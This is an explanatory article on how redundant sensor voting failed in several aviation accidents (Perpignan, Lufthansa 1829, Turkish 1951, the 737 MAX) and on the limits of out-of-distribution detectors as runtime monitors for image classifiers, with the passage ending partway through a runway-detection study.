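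The ATSB (2011) says in its notice closing the safety issue that the redesigned algorithm is not affected by incorrect data from any one unit. Airbus had believed the same of the earlier version, but the evidence was better this time because the company had reviewed how the size, length and frequency of spikes could affect the computers' use of every ADIRU reading. Airbus found weaknesses in the handling of several other quantities, but they mattered only if one unit was already out of use.

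Fixing the unit itself was harder. Its manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, tried to test for the fault directly by comparing the labels and values the unit sent with those it should have sent, but these checks interfered with the unit's most frequent tasks. The company instead made the dummy-reading test more sensitive. Two consecutive failures, rather than three, would count as a fault, and problems on two output lines would be enough to shut down that part of the unit.

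## Two faulty sensors outvoting a correct one: the Perpignan crash

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an Airbus A320 stalled at low altitude and crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, in southern France, killing all seven people aboard. False readings from one unit on the Qantas aircraft had got past a comparison with two good ones. This time, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at almost the same value, so a comparison would make the working sensor look faulty.

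The flight on 27 November 2008 was meant to check the leased aircraft's systems before XL Airways Germany returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* lists two XL pilots at the controls, an Air New Zealand pilot in the observer's seat and four engineers.

### How the sensors froze

Three days before the crash, workers had rinsed dust off the newly painted aircraft. According to the BEA's findings, quoted in Albright (2016), they did not protect the angle-of-attack sensors, and water got inside sensors 1 and 2. Each sensor has a vane that turns with the airflow. A heater keeps ice off the vane, but the Flight Safety Foundation notes that it does not warm the inside of the sensor. About 20 minutes after take-off, at 32,000 feet, the water froze on the bearings. The two vanes stopped at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees and stayed there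 for the remaining 40 minutes of the flight.

Those are normal angles in cruise, so at first the frozen readings were roughly correct and matched the third sensor's. They became wrong only when the aircraft slowed down, because a slower wing has to meet the air at a steeper angle to produce the same lift.

The BFU, Germany's accident investigator, explains in its *Interim Report* (2015) that the computers on the A321, a longer version of the A320, reject a unit's air data if its angle of attack is too far from the mean of all three. Suppose two sensors are frozen at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees while the third correctly reads 15. The mean is about 7.7, so the correct reading is 7.3 degrees away from it and the frozen ones are less than 4 degrees away. Using the median would make the gap larger, because the correct reading is 10.8 degrees from the middle value.

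Sensor 3 could not have helped the stall protection even before the computers rejected it, because they use only sensors 1 and 2 in their later calculations as long as they accept both. But the stall warning sounded at close to the correct angle of attack, so the BEA concluded that sensor 3 was still working.

### Why the stall protection did not act

The A320's protection works in stages as the angle of attack rises. At one threshold, the computers retract the speed brakes and stop trimming the nose upwards. At a higher one, they apply full thrust. Finally, they cap the angle below the stall, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. With two sensors stuck at about 4 degrees, the angle the computers used never reached any of these thresholds.

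Automatic trim made the failure worse. As an aircraft slows, the computers gradually tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the large, fixed-looking part of the tail, so that the pilot does not have to keep pulling. The protection would have stopped this movement if it had been working, but the stabiliser reached its full nose-up position in about 35 seconds and stayed there until the crash.

The frozen sensors also distorted the limit speeds on the pilots' displays. In steady flight, lift has to equal weight, so as a rough approximation *V*²(*α* − *α*₀) stays constant, where *V* is the speed, *α* the angle of attack and *α*₀ the angle at which the wing produces no lift. A computer can therefore estimate the speed at which the aircraft will reach a limiting angle *α*ₗ:

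*V*ₗ = *V* × √((*α* − *α*₀) / (*α*ₗ − *α*₀)).

If *α* is stuck, the square root is constant and the estimated limit falls in proportion to the speed, as the BEA found. If the constant is 0.7, for example, the displayed limit is 95 knots when the speed is 136 knots and 69 knots when the speed is 99, so a crew waiting to reach the limit will stall first.

### What the crew could have noticed

One of the aircraft's checks did detect the problem. The computers estimated the aircraft's weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. With the measured angle stuck, the first estimate falls as the aircraft slows, by about 28% for a 15% loss of speed under the approximation above. The two estimates diverged, and a message to check the gross weight appeared on the flight-management screen, but nobody noticed it.

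This comparison succeeded because fuel consumption does not depend on the angle-of-attack sensors. But it did not trigger a reversion. It produced a message about weight, and a crew would have had to work out for themselves that the message cast doubt on the stall protection.

The other clue was the airspeed, which the pilots could have compared with the minimum speeds that the programme of checks gave for the aircraft's weight. They did not call out those minimums before starting. When the captain asked for the speeds, the Air New Zealand pilot told him just to slow down until the automatic thrust came on. Seven seconds before the stall warning, the aircraft slowed past 107 knots, the speed at which the protection should have stopped it from slowing further.

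### A reversion at the worst moment

The BEA's timeline shows how little time the crew had after that.

| Time from first stall warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7 s | Speed falls through 107 knots |
| 0 s | Stall warning sounds at 99 knots and about 2,900 feet; within a second, the thrust levers move to full power |
| 10 s | Normal law changes to direct law, and automatic trim stops |
| 15 s | Speed reaches 138 knots, with the wings almost level |
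| 18 s | The nose begins to rise again, although the captain soon pushes the stick fully forward |
| 35 s | The nose is 52 degrees up, and the "abnormal attitudes" law takes over |
| 62 s | The recording ends |

The captain followed the standard technique for an approaching stall, and the first recovery nearly worked. But full thrust from the engines below the wings pushed the nose up, as did the stabiliser, and together they overpowered the elevators.

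Diverging airspeed readings, not the frozen sensors, triggered the change to direct law. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the aircraft's rolling and pitching made the readings diverge, and the computers classified this as a failure of all three air data units. In direct law, the pilot has to trim by hand, and the displays showed the message "USE MAN PITCH TRIM". None of the three pilots reacted to it. The captain did not turn the trim wheel or reduce thrust for any length of time.

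The reversion therefore left the captain with an aircraft that was probably recoverable, but only if the captain corrected a stabiliser position that the automatic system had set before it switched off. When a system hands over control without first putting the aircraft into a manageable state, the person taking over has to know what that state is. The captain had less than a minute to find out, and the aircraft's attitude was changing violently for most of that time.

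### The sensor failure and the improvised test

Ice disabled the protection, but for 40 minutes this had no effect on how the aircraft flew. On an ordinary flight, the crew would probably have landed without coming close enough to a stall to need it. The low-speed check deliberately brought the aircraft close to a stall, with the protection as the main safeguard against one.

Airbus's manual for such checks requires the crew to anticipate that the system under test may not work, and to decide beforehand when to stop. It specifies an altitude of about 14,000 feet for this check, but the pilots did it at about 3,000 feet, on an approach to land. They had no training in test flying, and an air traffic controller had refused to allow manoeuvres that weren't in their flight plan, so they were fitting checks in where they could. The captain had proposed postponing this one or dropping it.

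*A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* reproduces the official cause, which combines the improvised demonstration with the blocked sensors. This seems right, since either alone would probably have been harmless. The check revealed a hidden fault, as it was meant to, but at a height too low for the aircraft to recover.

The BEA recommended tighter rules for such flights, better warnings when control laws change and better training in handling approaches to stall. It also asked that manufacturers test equipment as installed on the aircraft. The European Union adopted rules for maintenance check flights in 2019, including requirements for crew experience.

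### Why the vote was less reliable than it looked

The only case Airbus had foreseen for the A330 and A340 was two sensors deviating together, which it judged "extremely improbable". The ATSB reports that Airbus had already identified this case for the A320. Airbus based its A330 and A340 estimate on failure analyses from the makers of the air data units. Those analyses probably did not cover workers spraying two sensors on the same afternoon.

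The rinse led to a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several redundant channels fail in the same way. Invented figures can show how much this can weaken a vote. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of jamming on a given flight, and two that jam independently have a 1 in 10 chance of stopping at similar angles. Suppose also that one flight in a million follows a careless rinse, and that half of these rinses make two sensors freeze together.

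| Event | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| One sensor jams and the other two are right | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Two sensors jam independently at similar angles | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One rinse makes two sensors freeze at similar angles | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

If sensors failed independently, a two-to-one majority would be right about a million times for every time it was wrong. The rinse reduces those odds to about 60 to 1. It also makes the two false readings agree, because both vanes freeze in the same cold air with the aircraft flying at the same angle. Two learned models can similarly outvote a correct third if training has given them the same errors.

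Adding more sensors of the same type would help only a little, because the same hose could wet all of them. Machining oil could also affect several sensors at once. EASA describes sensors in which the manufacturer had left some behind, and the oil thickened in the cold at cruising altitude and slowed the vanes.

### Lufthansa 1829: the opposite error from the same fault

On 5 November 2014, two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at about 4.5 degrees while it was climbing from Bilbao with 109 people aboard. The frozen value was close to the one at Perpignan, but this time the computers treated a safe angle as dangerous, because the threshold for stall protection falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. At 67.5% of that speed, the threshold was 4.2 degrees.

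The co-pilot disconnected the autopilot after noticing odd speed indications, and the protection immediately pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute until the captain pulled the stick fully back. The crew levelled off at about 27,000 feet, but the captain had to keep pulling to hold that altitude. A minute after the upset began, the computers rejected the air data from unit 3, whose angle-of-attack sensor was the only one working.

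The crew eventually triggered the reversion themselves. They found no suitable procedure in their handbook, so they exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground, who could see all three angles. At the technicians' suggestion, the crew first switched off unit 3, the good one, which changed nothing. The technicians then realised that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. Almost an hour after the upset, the crew switched off unit 2. This forced the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the faulty protection, and the autopilot worked again.

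The BFU reports that an examination found no damage or contamination that would explain the blockage. The evidence for freezing is therefore the recorded data, in which both angles stay constant until the descent.

Airbus' *AOA Blocked* (2012) had already given crews of certain A320-family aircraft an emergency procedure for blocked sensors. They were to switch off two of the three air data units if, for example, the strip marking the protection speed jumped by more than 30 knots during a manoeuvre. It did not matter much which two, because the aim was to disable the protection. After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus issued a similar procedure for the whole family, and EASA made it mandatory the next day.

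This reversion was manual and depended on pilots spotting a movement on a display. The FAA later also ordered airlines to inspect or replace certain sensors, and EASA allowed them to remove the emergency procedure from the manuals of aircraft with particular combinations of sensors and flight computers.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: a second altimeter that could not intervene

A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. On 25 February 2009, the left altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam gave a height of −8 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used that reading and cut the thrust as if the aircraft were about to land, although it was just under 2,000 feet up.

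The right-hand altimeter was working. Comparing it with the left-hand one could have shown that neither was a safe basis for cutting the thrust, though it would not have shown which was wrong. A check against the ordinary altimeter, which uses air pressure, might have identified the false reading.

Low thrust seemed normal at first because the aircraft was joining its descent path from above and needed to lose height and speed. According to Lacagnina (2010), the pilots did not respond to the falling airspeed until the stick shaker vibrated the controls to warn of a stall. By the time they applied full thrust, the aircraft was too low to recover, and nine people died. In 2014, the US regulator ordered airlines to replace the autothrottle computers on certain 737s so that a single false height reading would not have this effect.

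### The 737 MAX: one sensor with power over the trim

Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, which had an automatic function called MCAS that tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. Each aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side (Fear of Landing, *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*, 2023), but MCAS used only one at a time.

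On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor failed just after take-off. The BEA concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor's vane, according to Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*. In both cases, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could counter it with the trim switches on their controls, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches.

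Earlier 737s compared the two sensors, but only to inform the crew. On the 737-800, a written alert appears if the angles differ by more than 10 degrees for at least 10 seconds. BEA's *Incidents to the Boeing 737-800 registered F-GZHO* (2020) explains that each side's computers still keep using their own sensor. The comparison can also miss a slow decline. In the incidents the BEA investigated, recorded data showed a sensor deteriorating almost three years before the crew saw the alert. On most MAX aircraft, including the two that crashed, the alert did not work, because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display.

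Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA cleared a redesigned version in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the controls. With two sensors, the computer still cannot identify the faulty one, but it can safely leave MCAS off because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

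## Image classifiers: defining where a learned system stops being reliable

The redesigned 737 MAX can compare its two angle-of-attack sensors because both measure the same physical quantity, and engineers know roughly how far apart two good readings should be. The limits of the flight envelope are also measurable, so a computer can calculate how close the aircraft is to each one.

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, contains photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier's input is 3,072 numbers. Whether the classifier is reliable on a photograph depends on how these numbers combine. No single number has a safe range of its own, because a dark pixel in the top left corner is as normal for a cat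 as for a truck.

Engineers cannot map the competence envelope by testing either. Testing every combination of ten values for each of four flight quantities would take 10,000 tests, but doing the same for a classifier's 3,072 input values would take 10³⁰⁷². Real photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, but nobody can describe which part. Developers therefore test the classifier on a sample of photographs and report its average accuracy, which measures how often it fails but does not identify where in the space it fails.

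### Model scope and training distribution

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give a formal version of the competence envelope, the model scope. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's answer for an input *x*, and Ω(*x*) is the correct answer, then

scope(*f*) = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}.

A perfect monitor would accept every input in this set and reject all others:

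*m*(*x*) = 0 if *x* is in scope(*f*), and 1 otherwise.

Nobody can reach this target by checking answers, since a monitor that could compute Ω(*x*) would make the classifier unnecessary. With two classes, such as cats and dogs, a perfect monitor would turn even a bad classifier into a perfect one, because any image wrongly labelled "cat" would have to be a dog.

Most researchers therefore use a substitute. They take the set *D* of inputs from the training distribution, meaning those that the process behind the training data could have produced, and try to build an OOD detector:

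*n*(*x*) = 0 if *x* is in *D*, and 1 otherwise.

Retraining the network changes its scope, and so changes which inputs a perfect monitor should reject, whereas the set *D* depends only on the data. Substituting *D* for the scope works if the network is right about whatever resembles its training data and wrong about everything else.

### Photographs that get brighter

Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps to show how hard it is to say where *D* ends. A ResNet-34, a common type of image network, classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the photographs got brighter. At some point the photographs stopped resembling the training data, but none of the steps is an obvious boundary.

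If a monitor saw equal numbers of photographs at each brightness level and rejected all those at or above a certain level, the accuracy figures would determine how well it performed.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy at this level | Errors caught by rejecting from this level up | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 95% | 65% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 80% | 35% |
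| 4 | 37.9% | 47% | 14% |

All of these lines are poor, because the network is sometimes right and sometimes wrong at every level. In one example, it correctly labels a cat at factor 4 but misclassifies an unaltered frog.

The cat is an unfamiliar input that the network handles correctly. An OOD detector that rejected it would be working as designed, but the classifier's user would see a false alarm. Such cases become more common as networks improve. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao tested networks on ImageNet-R, which shows objects from ImageNet in other visual styles. ImageNet itself is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 36% of the ImageNet-R images correctly, while a version trained with CLIP, a method that learns from pictures paired with text, labelled 61% correctly. Rejecting the whole set would therefore discard far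 more correct answers from the better network.

The frog is a familiar input that the network misclassifies, like the European road sign that falls into a gap in the model. An ideal OOD detector would not flag this error because nothing about the input looks unusual, which makes it the more dangerous mismatch.

Guérin and colleagues mention that "outside" can be defined unambiguously by calling a set of images out-of-distribution (OOD) when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This definition could help a monitor that looks for a decline over many inputs, but not one that has to decide about a single image.

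### How detectors compute a score

The layers of a classifier network turn the pixels into a shorter list of numbers called features. The last layer turns the features into one number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The classifier's prediction is the class with the highest probability. Many detectors leave the network unchanged and compute a score from its logits or features.

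*Maximum softmax probability* is simply the highest *p*ₖ. The *energy score* is log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), which is large when at least one logit is large. Invented figures for a network that knows only planes, cats and trucks show how the two can disagree:

| Picture | Logits for plane, cat, truck | Highest probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 1, 6, 1 | 98.7% | 6.0 |
| Truck carrying a plane | 5, 0, 5 | 49.8% | 5.7 |
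| Fog | −3, 2, −3 | 98.7% | 2.0 |
| Dog | 1, 5.8, 1.2 | 98.2% | 5.8 |

For the cat, exp(6) is about 403.4 and exp(1) about 2.7, so the sum is 408.9. The highest probability is 403.4 / 408.9, or 98.7%, and the logarithm of the sum is 6.0.

Suppose the monitor uses one of two rules: reject pictures with a softmax probability below 90%, or reject pictures with an energy score below 4. The first rule rejects only the truck carrying a plane, although both objects are familiar. The second rejects only the fog, whose logits are all 4 lower than the cat's. Softmax gives the fog and the cat the same probabilities because it depends only on the differences between logits. Both rules accept the picture of a dog that the classifier labels a cat.

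Other detectors use the features. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a picture's features *h* are from the average *μ* of the nearest class, after allowing for how much the features normally vary. Its square is

(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*),

where Σ is now the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary and move together. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture that is 2 units from the average cat along the first feature gets a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1. One that is 2 units away along the second gets (2/0.5)² = 16, and is much more suspicious.

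A *nearest-neighbour* detector measures how far the picture's features are from those of the closest training picture, or the *k*-th closest, so it needs no assumption about the shape of a class. *Box abstraction* records the smallest and largest value of each feature among the training pictures and rejects anything outside the resulting box. It needs no threshold, but a few odd training pictures can stretch the box.

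A detector that relies on a network's features cannot pick up a difference that those features do not capture. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on planes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. They tested a detector based on Mahalanobis distance and measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. It scored 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. Training had rewarded the network only for separating cats from vehicles, and its features for cats and dogs largely overlapped.

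Li and colleagues argue that this is a flaw in the whole approach. Scores based on logits measure whether the network is unsure which class to choose, and scores based on features measure whether its internal response is unusual. Neither measures whether the image comes from outside the training distribution. For example, a photograph with several ImageNet objects in it makes a network uncertain even though the photograph is familiar. Li and colleagues apply the same argument to methods that measure disagreement among several networks, since that disagreement also reflects uncertainty about the class.

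Detection improves only slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues trained a simple detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor would have. Even with the largest network they tested, the detector wrongly ranked more than one in 20 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images on a hard set of new classes. They call this error irreducible, which seems too strong because their detector could only draw a flat boundary, and a more flexible one might have done better.

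### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested the substitute on three image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained test images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make a network fail. They used two networks for each of the 27 pairings, for a total of 54 tests.

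The researchers first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which set each image came from. On new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct answers. Based on the brightness figures, for example, a perfect OOD detector given an equal mix of original photographs and photographs at factor 3 would catch 88% of the errors, but 55% of the answers it rejected would be correct.

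Even these results may overstate how well OOD detection works, because they depend on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test. The ResNet-34 misclassified 6.3% of familiar images. At that error rate, a perfect OOD detector would catch 94% of all errors if half the images belonged to new classes, but only 14% if one in 100 did, because most errors would then occur on familiar images. Many real systems probably encounter a proportion closer to one in 100, at least while they stay within their operational design domain.

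The researchers then compared six real monitors: maximum softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance, box abstraction, and the first two again with ReAct, a method that clips the largest features. The monitors ranked differently at finding OOD images than at finding errors. Box abstraction, for example, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding OOD images. A designer who relied on OOD results could therefore choose the wrong monitor for catching errors.

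These tests used small images and networks that are now old. For each monitor that needed a threshold, the researchers also chose the one that best balanced misses and false alarms, which a designer could not know in advance. The real monitors would probably do worse in service, but this does not weaken the result for the perfect detector, which has no threshold.

The definition of model scope also suggested leaving misclassified training images out when fitting the boxes. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor meant to recognise errors should not treat these as examples of safe inputs. In the 54 tests, leaving such images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

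### Scoring monitors on errors

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, which compared how well methods from several research fields detect a classifier's failures. Maximum softmax probability, one of the simplest methods, performed best overall.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found part of the reason. They collected 31,807 images of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, removing ambiguous ones by hand, and tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC, as a percentage, for some of the detectors.

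| Detector | Finding new classes | Finding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 55.0 |

Yang and colleagues found that maximum logit and maximum softmax rank new classes almost identically. Maximum logit appears slightly better at detecting them because it gives higher scores to ordinary ImageNet photographs that the network has misclassified. Those photographs are familiar, so scoring them higher improves the result on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, but in a trigger it would let more errors through.

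Newer detectors can also react strongly to harmless changes. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the network still recognised with 98% confidence. Two newer detectors had ranked the original as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images, but they ranked the zoomed version as more familiar than just over 61% of them.

Averly and Chao also found that maximum softmax was best at detecting misclassified images, and that errors were usually easier to detect in more accurate networks. They suggest setting the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified images, rather than the usual 95% of all familiar images. This makes the monitor stricter, and most of the additional familiar images it rejects are ones the network misclassified.

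### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs as a precaution

The case for OOD detection is strongest in safety engineering. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers base safety claims on evidence about a defined operating environment, so no one can assume those claims hold outside it. A network may classify an unfamiliar input correctly, but there is no good reason to expect it to. A similar principle applies when a flight computer rejects a sensor unit for the rest of the flight.

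Scoring monitors on errors also has a practical weakness. Guérin and colleagues say that errors are easy to count because researchers have labelled test images. That is true in the laboratory, but the inputs that matter most may be ones that nobody thought to collect. A monitor that finds errors well on brightened photographs may be useless in smoke. OOD tests have the same weakness, because researchers also have to choose the unfamiliar images.

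The two positions can be reconciled, because unfamiliarity can be a useful signal for a trigger even if a designer judges the trigger by how many errors it stops and how many correct answers it rejects. Guérin and colleagues themselves recommend including OOD images in tests of error detection. How much precaution is worthwhile depends on the fallback, as it does with any false alarm.

### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

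OpenOOD is a widely used set of standard tests for OOD detectors. *Near* OOD images show new classes similar to the training classes, and *far* OOD images have very different content. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) gives CIFAR-100 as an example of near OOD and handwritten digits as an example of far OOD.

A common measure is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Researchers call this the false positive rate, but for a trigger it is the rate of missed detections. At this threshold the detector also rejects 5% of familiar images, so even one that caught every unfamiliar image would raise frequent false alarms.

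*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares 12 detectors on OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, using a network called Swin-T. The paper's new method did best, but still accepted 39% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 58% for maximum softmax. On the hardest near-OOD set it accepted 70%. A detector called ASH accepted 95%, the same share as for familiar images, so on this network it did not separate the two. A version of ASH had done best of the nine detectors in one of Yang and colleagues' tests with older networks.

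In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched ImageNet's own test data, where some labels are wrong, for images that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. Earlier annotators had been unable to assign 2,597 of the 50,000 images to any class. Two experienced annotators examined each of these images with the help of a language model and reverse image searches, and a third settled disagreements with them. They concluded that 655 images showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray", and that 962 did contain an ImageNet object. They could not settle on a label for the remaining 980, so the boundary of the classes was unclear even to people with plenty of time and help.

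Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on the 655 images. With one of the most accurate networks, the best detector accepted 65% of them. On other test sets, the best result for the same network ranged from 1.2% for photographs of plants to 48%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results. But the 655 images are unusually difficult, because people had mistaken them for familiar classes. They make up only 1.3% of ImageNet's test data.

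A further experiment complicates Li and colleagues' argument. Some networks classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, and researchers can add names of other things it might show. The best such network accepted 51% of the 655 images when the added names came from a language model, but only 6% when they were the true names of the unfamiliar objects. Its features therefore contained most of the information needed, but a monitor could use it only if the unfamiliar objects were known in advance.

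No detector is best in all cases. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on two types of network. Simple probability scores, including maximum softmax, were again best at finding ordinary errors. For unfamiliar images, the best type of score depended on the network and on how different the images were. The researchers also tried to use the arrangement of a network's features to predict a shortlist of detectors that would suit it. This worked between closely related networks, but on ImageNet networks a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

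Detectors are also difficult to tune. Researchers developed most of them on everyday photographs, so *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adjusted the detectors' settings separately for each benchmark, using sample out-of-distribution images where the benchmark supplied them. The designer of a real trigger has no sample of the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet.

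### When OOD detection is learnable

In learning theory, a task is learnable if some method can get as close as we like to the best possible result, given enough training examples, in every situation within a specified set. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the method is trained only on familiar examples but must work whatever the unfamiliar ones turn out to be.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs is impossible without restrictions. One obstacle is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. A viola and a violin can look identical in a photograph, so no rule can reliably separate them if only violins are familiar. The task can also be impossible without overlap. A kind of scene that appears in no training picture may be familiar but rare, or it may be new. The training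 data fit both possibilities, so any rule will be wrong in one of them.

Fang and colleagues also found that OOD detection is learnable under some conditions, such as when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. For a basic type of neural network, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ of CIFAR-10's size, so the guarantee has little practical value. The researchers conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

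Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may vary from one situation to another. Under this definition, it is still not enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, but detection is learnable if there is a gap between them. If every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance *τ* from every familiar one, a nearest-neighbour detector with *k* = 1 can accept whatever lies within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill in the familiar region. Detection is also learnable without a gap if the two kinds of input don't overlap and the probability of familiar or unfamiliar inputs changes gradually from one input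 to the next.

The gap condition explains why detectors do well on photographs of plants and badly on near misses. The gap must also exist in the space where the monitor measures distance, and the features of the plane, cat and truck network left almost none between cats and dogs. Brightening a photograph leaves no gap, because each step can be as small as we like. Even where the gap exists, the theory covers only unfamiliar inputs. The frog that the ResNet-34 misclassified was an ordinary test photograph, so a detector that met every condition would still have accepted it.

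## Runway detection: three kinds of monitor tested together

A monitor for a CIFAR-10 classifier can use only the picture and the network's response to it. On an aircraft, other instruments measure position and orientation, so a monitor can also check whether these are within the range the network was designed for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined this kind of check with one on the picture and one on the network, and measured how much each contributed.

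The application is vision-based landing, in which a computer works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. The tests cover the first step, in which a neural network finds the runway and draws a rectangle around it.

### The operational design domain as a cone

The idea of an operational design domain (ODD) came to aviation from the car industry, where engineers build it up from driving scenarios. For aircraft, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) proposed defining it by measurable parameters instead. The ODD for runway detection follows this approach in part. The runway must have standard painted markings and be fully visible, the weather must be clear and the time daytime, and the aircraft must be within these limits for exactly one runway:

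| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance from the runway along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | −2.2 to −3.8 degrees |
| Sideways angle of the approach path | −4 to 4 degrees |
| Roll | −10 to 10 degrees |
| Pitch | −8 to 0 degrees |
| Yaw | −10 to 10 degrees |

The distance and the two path angles confine the aircraft to a roughly cone-shaped space in front of the runway, and the other limits cover how far it may be tilted or turned. A computer can check whether the aircraft is within the limits by comparing six numbers with them, which is impossible for the competence envelope of an image classifier. But the cone describes where aircraft fly when landing, and the network may not work equally well throughout it. A runway 45 metres wide spans about 17 degrees of the camera's view at the near end of the cone and less than half a degree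 at the far end.

The network's training images came from LARD, a public collection made for this task. Its training set has 12,212 synthetic images, generated with Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of them, or 64%, were inside the cone. A monitor that treated everything resembling the training set as safe would therefore have accepted many views that the ODD excludes.

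The researchers removed the other 4,344 images, which left 27 runways. They trained the network on 22 of these and kept five to check its progress. They split the images by runway because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have tested the network on scenes it had practically learned already.

### The three monitors

The *position check* compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. It is an ordinary rule, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. It needs accurate data from sensors such as GPS. It covers only part of the ODD because LARD does not record the weather.

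The *image check* measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which is low when the picture has little contrast. For each property, the researchers fitted a curve to the training images' values and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects a picture if any of its four values falls outside the remaining range.

The *network check* applies box abstraction to the values in the network's last layer. The researchers used only correct detections to set the box, as Guérin and colleagues recommended.

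Dario and colleagues use the term "OOD monitor" only for checks like the second, which do not use the network. They call a check on the network's internal values an "out-of-model-scope monitor". Again following Guérin and colleagues, they judge it by whether it catches errors.

The position and image checks run before the network, and the network check runs after it. The researchers scored every combination with three measures:

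- safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / all images
- residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / all images
- availability cost = correct outputs rejected / all images

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the network's error rate without a monitor. An output counts as wrong if the network misses the runway or draws a rectangle that does not match it.

### Results on ordinary images

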